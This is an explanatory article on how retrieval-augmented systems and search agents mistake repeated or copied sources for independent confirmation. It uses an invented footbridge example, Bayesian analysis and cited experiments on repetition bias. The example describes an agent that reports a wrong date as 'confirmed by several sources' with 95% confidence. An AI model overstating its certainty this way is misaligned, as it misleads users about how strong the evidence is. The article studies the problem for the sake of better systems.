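# Repeated sources and false confidence in retrieval-augmented answers

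## How can a system that searches for evidence end up confirming itself?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents related to a question and passes them to a language model, which then writes the answer. Search gives the model information beyond its training, such as this week's news or a company's private files, and lets the user look up the passages behind the answer. Web-connected chatbots and many in-house question-answering tools work this way.

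Retrieval-augmented answers depend on documents, and documents are often copied from one another. A search may return five pages that agree on a date because four of them took it from the fifth. Journalists and intelligence analysts use the terms circular reporting and false confirmation for the error of treating information from one source as if it came from several. A reader who misses the common source will have false confidence, meaning more confidence than the evidence warrants. A program that searches on a user's behalf can make the same mistake, and if it searches repeatedly, it can count a single page as new evidence each time it finds it.

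### From a question to a handful of passages

*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual, 2026) divides the method into indexing, retrieval and generation. During indexing, which happens before anyone asks a question, software cuts every document in the collection into passages called chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors.

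When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the part of the system that selects documents, then compares the question with the stored passages. A common measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, p) = (e_q · e_p) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_p‖)

Here e_q is the vector of the question and e_p the vector of one passage. The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The retriever places the k highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, in the context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces an answer. *From Ranking to Selection* (2025) describes a further step that many systems use. A fast retriever first picks a larger set of candidates, then a reranker scores each one again for relevance, and a fixed number from the top go to the model.

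The formula scores each passage using only that passage and the question. So if two passages are nearly identical, their vectors and scores are too, and they land next to each other in the ranking. Suppose k is 5 and the best passage scores 0.83. If the collection holds four near-copies of it, with scores between 0.81 and 0.83, they fill all five places together, and a different passage at 0.79 never reaches the model, however useful it might have been. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a mismatch between the retriever, which typically scores documents one at a time, and the model, which receives them together. They say repetition could reinforce a correct answer, crowd out other evidence, or inflate confidence.

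Near-duplicate passages are common, and some of them come from the indexing itself. Engineers let neighbouring passages overlap so that important sentences aren't split between them. In the system Vuong, Pham and colleagues built in *CORE* (2026), a passage runs to 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words) and a new one starts every 768, so a full-length passage shares a quarter of its text with the next. Duplicate documents also produce near-duplicate passages, as do headers and legal notices repeated across a website. Some retrievers lower a passage's score when it resembles one they have already chosen, but the basic method doesn't include this step.

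### Searching more than once

Early RAG systems searched once per question. A search agent is a language model that issues a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. Vuong and colleagues write the context at turn t as

Cₜ = [I, x, y₀, O₀, …, yₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁]

where I stands for the instructions, x for the user's question, each y for something the agent wrote (its reasoning and its queries) and each O for what the tools returned. The list only grows. A passage that arrived at the first search is still there at the twentieth, beside everything the agent has written about it since. Some agents summarise or trim the history to save space, in which case the model is working partly from its own summaries.

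Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes a current commercial system in which the model, Claude, determines when to search and can search repeatedly within one request. It typically runs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. The basic version adds every result to the context, while newer versions let the model write code to filter the results first.

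A retrieval system stops searching when it judges that it has enough evidence, and developers often define "enough" as an amount of support. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends a "retrieval budget", a stopping rule under which the model answers an ordinary question once the top results contain "enough citable support". The prompt for the research agent in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) requires an answer "supported by multiple sources" and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Such instructions give an agent a reason to count sources. The research agent's prompt also asks for different angles, but it leaves the model to work out whether two documents are separate sources or repeat the same one.

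A system that counts repeated pages as new evidence will find many of them, because the retriever usually receives only the latest query. It has no record of earlier queries or of the pages the agent has opened. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a basketball player from the 1996 draft who returned to his first team and won the most-valuable-player award in consecutive seasons. The agent reads about Kobe Bryant and then Allen Iverson, rules both out, and searches for point guards from the same draft. Because the new query resembles the old ones, the retriever returns pages the agent has already read and misses the page it needs. In the search logs that Chen and colleagues analysed, more than half of the pages an agent had opened turned up again in a later search.

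### Four kinds of repetition

The simplest kind of repetition occurs when two queries, sent one after the other or in parallel, return the same page. Because the earlier text is still in the context, the second copy takes up space "without adding new evidence", as Vuong and colleagues put it. Software can catch this by comparing page addresses, if someone has built that check.

Comparing addresses does not catch copies, which are documents at different addresses with the same or nearly the same words. News outlets produce many of them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) lists how this happens: dozens of papers reprint one agency story, publications with the same owner share articles, publishers license each other's columns, and many outlets print the same press release. None of this is improper, and for some purposes every copy should be counted. *Arabic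 Financial NLP* (2026) describes an explanation that appears unchanged in ten news articles. Someone studying how far the explanation spread should count all ten, but someone asking how many people reached it independently should not.

Rewrites are harder to spot because they repeat a document's content at a different address and in different words, without adding any information. A rewrite may also omit the attribution. If a reporter wrote "management attributed the fall to exchange rates" and a rewriter changes this to "exchange rates caused the fall", the company's explanation looks like the rewriter's own finding, and a later reader will think two parties agree.

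The last kind is the agent's own earlier output. Many agents write notes to a store that they can search later. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a closed loop, because the agent's output becomes its input. The paper studies stores that only ever add entries. In these stores, a wrong note is never removed, and other notes can only dilute it.

Storage can also change what a note claims. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, examined memory software that condenses conversations into short facts for later use. One product turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". The stored sentence omits both the source and the hint of hearsay, so when it is retrieved, nothing in it shows how weak its basis was. Splitting the work among several agents does not remove the problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language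 Models* points out that three agents using the same document collection, or the same earlier generated summary, may supply much less independent information than one would expect from three messages.

### A wrong date in four searches

An invented case shows the four kinds working together. The footbridge at Tarnbrook opened in 1936. Decades later, a volunteer at the town's history society mistakenly gave the year as 1926 on the society's website, and nobody noticed. A user asks a search agent when the bridge opened. The retriever returns three passages per search, and the agent keeps a store of notes.

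The agent first searches for "Tarnbrook footbridge opening year" and gets three passages. Two are about a ferry, and the third, from the society's page, gives 1926. The agent sensibly saves the note "One local site gives 1926; look for a second source", but the memory software shortens it to "Tarnbrook footbridge: opened 1926".

The agent's second search is "Tarnbrook footbridge history opened". The society's passage ranks first, and the adjacent passage, which overlaps it and also contains the date, ranks second. Third is a page from the regional tourist board, whose staff pasted in the society's paragraph. The agent writes, "A second source confirms 1926." It doesn't see the fourth result, a June 1936 newspaper report by a reporter who attended the opening, because the search returns only the top three.

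At this step the agent treats repetition as corroboration, which is the support a claim gains from another source at least partly independent of the earlier ones. Until that sentence, its conclusion had matched its evidence, which was one unchecked page. The tourist board's staff pasted the text without looking into the date. There was a small chance that they would have caught the error while pasting, but otherwise the agent has gained no evidence about the bridge since search 1.

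The third search, "Tarnbrook footbridge 1926", now includes the date, which raises pages that contain 1926 and pushes the newspaper report further down. The retriever returns a travel blog that retells the tourist board's text, a hotel page that repeats the board's paragraph, and the board's page again.

In search 4, the agent consults its own notes and finds "Tarnbrook footbridge: opened 1926", with no source or mention of uncertainty. It answers that the bridge opened in 1926, "confirmed by several sources", and puts its confidence at 95%.

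| After search | Retrieved passages giving 1926 | Where they came from | Origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 website | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 websites | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 websites | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 websites and the agent's own notes | 1 |

An origin is the first source of a claim that a group of documents shares. Here, the origin is always the volunteer's typing error. Nobody lied, and the model made up no facts. The agent was in a confirmation loop, a cycle in which a system retrieves the same origin again, or its own earlier output, and treats it as new support. More searches of the same kind would have raised the left-hand numbers without changing the last column.

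### Wording, derivation, gathering and truth

If the agent had checked how similar the pages were, it would have caught the tourist board and the hotel but missed the blog. Metales and colleagues distinguish four properties, any of which can hold without the others: whether two texts are similar in wording, whether one derives from the other, whether their authors gathered their information separately, and whether the claim is true.

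Two pages can share most of their words because they derive from a common template, yet contain different facts. The Tarnbrook blog derives from the tourist board's page but shares few of its phrases. If two journalists each summarise the same press release, neither article derives from the other, but the journalists did not gather their information separately. Metales and colleagues also warn of collusion, in which distinct outlets agree on a false story and each writes its own version. A word-for-word copy of the 1936 newspaper report would be correct but would add almost nothing to the original. Information gathered separately can also be wrong, since two elderly residents interviewed separately could both misremember the year.

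The four also differ in the evidence needed to establish them. A program can measure similarity of wording from the texts alone, and it can use clues in the texts to estimate whether one derives from the other. But a text usually doesn't show how its author learned a fact. Establishing that requires provenance, the record of where a document or claim came from and what it derives from.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, show how to count sources when such a record exists. Each record lists its parents, the records from which someone made it. A record without parents is its own root. For any other record, the roots are all the roots of its parents:

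Roots(r) = {r} if r has no parents; otherwise the union of Roots(j) over every parent j of r

Five summaries of one claim then lead back to one root. An agent's stored note doesn't add another root for the claim, because it shows only that the agent wrote it. If the links had been complete, the Tarnbrook agent would have traced all eight passages to the history society's page and counted them as one root.

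Alpay and Alpay describe this as accounting, not a test of independence. Two separate roots can still be wrong together, as when outlets collude, and a dependence goes undetected if its link is missing from the record. The travel blogger named no source, so a provenance record built from what the pages disclose would show no parents for the blog and count it as a second root for 1926.

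## How much should a second report of the same claim count?

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its news is true. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle this person has missed, that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". A second copy could show that the printer had smudged a figure in the first, but it can't show whether the reporter got the figure right, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

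Most repeated reports provide more evidence than a second copy of the same newspaper but less than a second reporter's independent account. A reader who knows, or can at least guess, how the reports came about can use probability theory to work out how much a repeat should count.

### What a follower's agreement adds

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He gives two cases against doing so. In one, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. In the other, a listener hears the same rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically. Goldman argues that the followers add nothing to the guru's opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same beliefs.

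His proof rests on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In odds form it reads:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

H is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true. The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. Suppose a source is right 65% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and a reader starts at even odds. A report in favour of H multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, which raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.65.

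If a second person, Y, then agrees with the first, X, the odds change again. This time the ratio has to allow for what X has already said:

P(Y agrees | X reported H, H is true) / P(Y agrees | X reported H, H is false)

A blind follower always agrees, whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 if Y repeats X only 80% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong (0.80/0.80). Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right. If Y investigated separately and is also right 65% of the time, the ratio is 1.86 again and the reader's belief rises to 0.78. Goldman also allows for a case between these two, in which Y hears X's reasons, tests them against objections X never considered, and then agrees.

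A reader who knows nothing about how Y came to agree must still decide whether to treat Y as independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that experts' opinions could count as independent until there was some reason to doubt it. Goldman rejected this because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. His caution seems even more warranted for web pages, since so much of their text comes from other pages.

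### When choosing whom to copy is informative

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle does not always hold. Alexandra (2014) explains why in a review of Coady's later book, *What to Believe Now*. Some people who can't judge a claim can still judge who is likely to be right about it, a skill Coady calls meta-expertise. A scientist from another field may accept the majority view on climate change without checking it, but the scientist's choice of whom to believe still gives a layperson some evidence for that view. Jennifer Lackey makes a related point, which Barnett discusses in *Belief Dependence* using the example of a logic exam. If Chad copies Beth's answer after satisfying himself that she is good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is.

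An invented example shows how much this can be worth. Let half of all sources be good ones, right 80% of the time, and half be poor ones, right 50% of the time. A reader who can't tell them apart should treat any one of them as 65% reliable. Now an editor, who also knows nothing about the claim itself, reprints good sources 80% of the time and poor ones 40% of the time. The probability that a source reports H and the editor reprints it is

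- if H is true: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.42
- if H is false: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18

That makes the odds 0.42/0.18, and the reader's belief rises from 0.65 to 0.70. A separate investigation as reliable as the first would have raised it to 0.78. More editors of the same kind would raise the belief further, but never past 0.80, because they can only show that the source is good, and good sources are right 80% of the time.

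Coady's objection is sound, but its effect is limited, and the ratio in Goldman's proof can accommodate it because a selective copier is more likely to repeat X when X is right. Y can therefore copy X and still add something. In the Tarnbrook example, the tourist board's copying adds nothing if its staff would have pasted the history society's paragraph whatever its quality, but it adds a little if they had turned down worse pages first. A search result rarely shows which happened. It also doesn't show the editors who read a claim and decided against printing it, so a reader who sees only the editors who printed it will tend to overrate them.

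Barnett's own test is whether the reader could have predicted the agreement. If learning X's opinion lets one predict Y's with certainty, the two opinions count as one. This applies even when nobody copies anybody. Dawn judges the sex of chicks by their head movements, and millions of people judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a bird is female, and the millions say that it is male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of one method. Pages that share no text can therefore still share an error if they rely on the same faulty database or counting method.

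### Estimates that share part of their error

In most of Goldman's cases, a second report counts either fully or not at all. For a case in between, suppose five newspapers estimate the size of a crowd from the same aerial photograph. The photograph misleads all five equally, perhaps because trees hid a side street, and each paper adds a counting error of its own. Averaging the estimates shrinks the counting errors, which partly cancel, but leaves the error from the photograph unchanged.

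Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the value of such estimates, with special attention to errors that follow a normal distribution. Let there be k estimates whose errors all have the same variance v, with a correlation of ρ between any two of the errors. The variance of their average is

v × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as precise:

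n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The value of n falls from k when ρ = 0 to 1 when ρ = 1, however large k is. For values of ρ in between, n rises with each added estimate but stays below 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler call these upper bounds "remarkably low". For example, five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 give an n of 5/4.2, or about 1.2, and adding more estimates can't raise it above 1.25.

| Correlation between errors | 5 estimates are worth | 20 estimates are worth | Ceiling |
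|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the crowd example, the correlation would be 0.8 if the photograph's error had a standard deviation of 2,000 people and the counting error one of 1,000, because the shared error would account for four-fifths of the variance. The average of the five papers would have a standard deviation of about 2,050. A reader who treated the papers as five separate investigations would calculate 1,000 and report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

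In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the reports' errors, not between the reports themselves. Two good thermometers in one room give nearly the same reading because the room has one temperature, so their agreement is no reason to discount either. If both came from a factory with a faulty scale, they would share an error, and the second reading should count for less. Agreement between documents is therefore weak evidence about ρ on its own.

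*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) derives the same formula from an explicit model of a shared source, then tests the effect of ignoring it. A small language model read invented memos about companies and estimated each company's revenue, and Bara combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate from one memo, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, a formula that assumed the estimates were independent produced ranges that contained the true figure only 26% of the time. With 16 estimates, each from a different memo, the same formula's ranges contained it 93% of the time, so the number of estimates was not itself the problem.

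A second formula, which accounted for the shared memo, did far better, staying between 85% and 94%. It still fell short of 95% because the language model tended to misread a memo the same way each time, so the estimates shared the model's mistakes as well as the memo's. Ten readings of one document by one model are likely to share both kinds of error.

### Yes-or-no claims from one source

Many claims that a search turns up are true or false, and the formula for normal errors fits them only roughly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give an exact treatment. In their model a source is right about a yes-or-no question with probability a. Several reports then pass on what the source said, and each report, separately, gets it backwards with probability e. Think of a press release and the journalists who summarise it: a is the chance that the press release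 is right, and e the chance that a journalist garbles it. A single report is correct if both steps went well or both went badly, so its reliability is

r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Shao and colleagues hold r at 0.65 and vary how much of the error comes from the press release rather than the journalists. They measure this by the dependence δ, the correlation between one report's being correct and another's. It ranges from 0, when the journalists make all the errors, to 1, when all the errors come from the press release.

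Take three reports that all say yes, a starting belief of 0.5 and δ = 0.3. For that dependence a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. Either the source said yes and all three reports passed it on, or it said no and all three got it backwards:

- if the claim is true: 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.387
- if the claim is false: 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.135

The likelihood ratio is about 2.87, which gives a belief of 0.74. One report multiplies the odds by 1.86, and 1.86 raised to the power 1.70 is 2.87, so the three reports together are worth 1.70 independent ones. The same steps give the other rows:

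| Dependence δ | Chance that the source is right | Three agreeing reports are worth | Belief after three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

After a single report the belief would be 0.65 in every row. The second column is also the ceiling on the belief, because further reports can establish what the source said, and after that the reader's belief equals the chance that the source was right. At δ = 0.3, three reports bring the belief to 0.74, and a hundred more could add only about a percentage point. The second report is worth 0.53 of an independent one and the third 0.18. Clemen and Winkler's formula, with δ in place of ρ, would count the three together as 1.88 independent reports instead of 1.70, and as 1.36 instead of 1.27 when δ is 0.6. The formula is a fair approximation for three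 reports, but it overstates the value of long runs of agreement. At δ = 0.3 its ceiling is 3.3 independent reports, while the exact ceiling is just under 1.8.

Now suppose the answer in five documents is yes, but all five are copies of one report. The right belief is still 0.65. A reader who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 1.86 five times and gets odds of about 22 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. The difference of 31 percentage points is false confidence caused entirely by repetition.

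### Why "count each source once" is only sometimes right

Counting each source once, however many documents repeat it, is correct when the documents are pure copies. When they aren't, this method discards evidence from the later reports about how accurately the first reporter passed on the source. At δ = 0.3, for example, counting three agreeing reports as one leaves the reader's confidence at 0.65 when the evidence supports 0.74.

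How much this costs depends on how one applies the rule. Shao and colleagues calculated the average squared distance between each rule's answer and the correct probability, for two sources with three reports each:

| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only each source's first report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
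| Give each source one vote, by majority of its reports | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

Keeping only the first report from a source is worse than the double counting it was meant to fix when dependence is weak, because a source's reports sometimes disagree. When a source gives two reports in favour of a claim and one against, the exact calculation counts the source as one report in favour. But the report against arrives first a third of the time, and a reader who keeps only that one counts the source as evidence against the claim. A majority vote among the source's reports avoids this error and does better than the first-report rule at every level below full dependence. A search tool that removes near-duplicates and keeps the highest-ranked document is closer to the first-report rule. When Shao and colleagues instructed language models to follow the first-report rule, whether it helped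 depended on the model and on δ.

It can also be hard to tell whether a document is a pure copy. Bara points out that a language model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it from what it learned in training. The paraphrase then carries some information of its own, though a reader can't easily tell a correction from an invention.

All these calculations assume that the reader knows how the reports depend on each other, and Bara proves that the reader can't learn this from the reports alone. When two reports, each 70% reliable, both support a claim, the claim's probability is 0.70 if the second report is a copy of the first and about 0.85 if it is independent. The reader sees the same two reports in both cases, so any single estimate must be off by at least 0.07 in one of them. To do better, the reader needs to know where the reports came from.

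### How people count

People often fail to make this distinction. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found in four experiments that participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement behind it traced back to a single source as when it came from independent ones. Bara cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) in which people neglected correlation and double counted information from common sources. Later evidence suggests that people do sometimes make the distinction. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten social media posts on one side of a debate about genetically modified crops, citing either a different expert each time or the same expert throughout. Confidence rose in both groups over the first four posts, then kept rising only for people who were reading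 new experts. A second experiment with the opposite claim produced the same pattern. However, every post named its expert, which is help that readers of the web often lack.

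## Do language models treat copies as confirmation?

In most controlled experiments, language models are more likely to accept a claim when their context repeats it, even if every repetition comes from one origin. This effect, known as repetition bias, ranges from zero to almost 70 percentage points. Its size depends on the model, whether the repetitions share their wording, whether they carry different outlets' names, and whether another document contradicts the claim.

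Almost all of the evidence comes from experiments that gave a model its documents in a single prompt. They show how models weigh documents, but reveal little about how an agent behaves over many searches.

### When the less trusted source repeats itself

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which source a model follows when two disagree, such as a government registry and a social media user who give different dates of birth for the same person. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They asked only about fictional entities, such as people, buildings and companies, so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In each of the 7,440 conflicts, the model saw two tables about the same entity, identical except for one value, and had to say which value was right.

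Schuster and colleagues presented every conflict to each model without sources, and then with each table credited to an invented source. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer and treated the change between the two versions as the effect of the sources. They also presented the tables in both orders, because an option's position affects how likely many models are to choose it.

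The models ranked the sources similarly, with government agencies first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

The researchers then set a government agency against social media users and strengthened the users' side in three ways:

| Support for the social media answer | Users named | Times the table appears | Average change in preference |
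|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 2 | 2 | 34 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 1 | 2 | 30 points |

This design separates the effect of a majority from the effect of repetition. In both conditions with a repeated table, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, while with a single table they stayed with the government's. If the models had been counting people, the two conditions with two users would have given similar results, but they did not. Showing the same user's table twice had nearly the full effect, even though it added no evidence.

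Source labels reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it. Models usually favored a table that had no source but appeared twice over one that had a named source but appeared once. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither table had a source.

The models in this experiment had to pick one of two answers without reasoning first, although the evidence often couldn't settle the question. Schuster and colleagues didn't include a "can't be answered" option when they tested repetition. They included one when they tested source preferences, but most models rarely chose it. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, for instance, gave it a probability below 4%, but Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion gave it 59% when the tables had no sources.

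### One report against three copies

Metales and colleagues removed the opposing document and asked whether a claim was true. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and placed them in short reports from invented outlets. Four models acted as judges, answering "true" or "false". Without any report, none of them accepted more than 1% of the claims. With reports, they accepted these shares:

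| Model | 1 report | 3 copies, 3 outlets | 3 copies, 1 outlet | 3 wordings, 3 outlets | 10 copies, 10 outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 44% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 85% |

Given three copies of a report, the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, switched their answers to "true" on 52 and 55 of the 80 claims, and neither switched away from "true" on any. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to "true" on 22 claims and away from it on 12, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so there were few answers left for copies to switch to "true". This is a different kind of failure, which removing duplicates can't fix.

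The judge models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. They had no independent way to tell which claims were true, so the experiment measured how much reporting each model needed to call an unfamiliar claim true. Three copies of the same text were usually enough for phi4.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report and was unsure about the rest. It accepted 59% after three copies and all of them after three differently worded reports. The true-or-false version hid most of this increase because Gemini, when forced to choose, already called 64% of the claims true after one report. With the "unsure" option, phi4 went from 33% to 96%. So copies did make Gemini, the strongest of the four judges, more likely to accept a claim than to answer "unsure", even though its rise on the forced choice wasn't significant.

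Outlet names had a large effect on the small models. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the claims when the three copies came from three outlets, but none when they all came from one. phi4 responded to both the repetition and the extra names. Neither model treated identical wording as a sign that the three outlets shared a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done so to some extent, since it accepted fewer claims from three identical reports than from three with different wording. But it would still have trusted a reworded copy as much as an independent report. With a note that the reports shared one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the copied claims, but the note barely affected the small models.

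When the copies were credited to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, phi4's acceptance fell to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 50%. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may look suspicious.

Llama 3.2 and phi4 both accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. To test whether the longer prompt caused this, Metales and colleagues placed three copies among seven reports on other subjects. Llama 3.2 fell to 40%, so length may explain much of its drop, but it doesn't explain phi4's, because phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims. Some of phi4's answers broke off before reaching a verdict, but even without those, it accepted only 61% after ten copies. The cause of the rest of phi4's drop hasn't been established. Testing only with ten copies would have made both models look considerably more resistant than they were.

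Prior knowledge gave the models some protection against repeated false claims. When a claim contradicted a fact that the models were likely to know, phi4 accepted it 7% of the time without reports and 24% after three copies. The acceptance rate rose from 6% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models showed similar resistance to reports of genuine changes to known facts, so a model that resists repeated errors may also resist correct updates, even when they are repeated.

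### Rewrites against distinct documents

Experiments with invented people are easier to control, but most users ask about the real world. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. The dataset, GroupQA, pairs them with 15,058 passages from web pages found through Google, with at least one passage on each side of every question. The passages carry no web address, date or publisher, so a model can judge them only by their text.

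For 200 of the questions, Naphade first recorded a model's answer without documents, then supplied up to ten documents that all opposed it. In one condition the documents came from different pages, and in the other they were another language model's rewrites of a single document. Naphade measured how often the answer changed and how many documents it took to change it.

| Model | Changed by distinct documents | Changed by rewrites | Distinct documents needed | Rewrites needed |
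|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 (labelled "FL") | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

All four models changed more answers after reading rewrites of one document than after reading distinct documents. But when distinct documents changed an answer, it took fewer of them on average. Naphade's results for Llama 3.1 70B show how both can be true. One or two distinct documents had more effect than the same number of rewrites, though rewrites overtook them as the context filled up. The averages in the last two columns also cover only the answers that changed. If rewrites eventually changed some answers that distinct documents never changed, those late changes would raise the rewrites' average.

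This is the reverse of what the evidence warrants, but Naphade did not match the two conditions for strength of evidence. The models that labelled the GroupQA passages rated about three-quarters of them as weak evidence, so a set of distinct pages may include several poor arguments, whereas every rewrite of a decent page is decent. With only 200 questions, a gap of six or seven points in a single model is also not very reliable. The result is more convincing because all four models agree, though they answered the same questions.

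Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then checked by removing each document in turn and measuring the change. The model named the correct document for 26% of the questions. Guessing would have succeeded around 11% of the time, since each question had about nine documents on average. A user who asks a model what persuaded it will therefore usually get the wrong document. Copies make the question harder, because removing one of five copies may change nothing even if removing all five would change the answer.

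Asking the models to reason made almost no difference either, shifting the average probability of a "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But the request came after the models had already answered, so this result may be weak evidence about models that reason before answering, as many current ones do.

### Why the experiments disagree

Two of these studies tested the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and got apparently opposite results. Schuster and colleagues found that it followed a repeated table, even when both copies came from the same user. Metales and colleagues found that three copies from one outlet did not persuade it that any claim was true. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two values and measured small changes in probability, so even a slight preference would show. Metales and colleagues asked for a verdict, and a model can move towards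 "true" without changing its verdict. They also used a compressed version of the model. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

The findings on conflicting documents are compatible, because disagreement can weaken repetition bias and still leave much of it. Naphade found that repetition had less effect when the model started with one document on each side. Llama 3.1 70B then gave distinct documents relatively more weight than rewrites, although smaller models still responded more strongly to rewrites in some cases. Schuster and colleagues found a strong effect of repetition despite an opposing document, but they never tested repetition without one, so the effect might have been larger still. In practice, one-sided search results are therefore more dangerous, and copies can produce them by pushing the dissenting page out of the context.

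Models also respond differently to exact copies and rewrites. Llama 3.2 accepted more claims from identical reports than from reworded ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite, and phi4 showed no significant difference. In contrast to other studies of exact copies, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that exact repetition had less effect on most of the models it covers than their response to a single message would predict, which suggests some sensitivity to dependence between sources. A test that uses only word-for-word copies could therefore make a strong model look safe when rewrites would still mislead it.

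Naphade found that larger models tended to stay closer to their original answers, whatever the documents contained. That makes them harder to mislead through repetition and harder to correct. When their answers did change, rewrites still changed more of them.

### Newer models and stated origins

The experiments so far mostly left models to infer that documents shared an origin. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, instead described the origin in the text. They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. In each invented scenario, observers recorded something, such as an object's location, and messengers passed the record on without adding anything. This let the researchers vary the numbers of messages, messengers and original observations separately.

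Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol all gave much more weight to a new observation than to a new messenger, as they should under probability theory. Repeating a report changed the choices of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, by 2 percentage points, and having another messenger deliver the same report changed them by 6. When the two messengers reported separate observations instead of a shared one, Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 59 points, GPT-5.4's by 75 and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.

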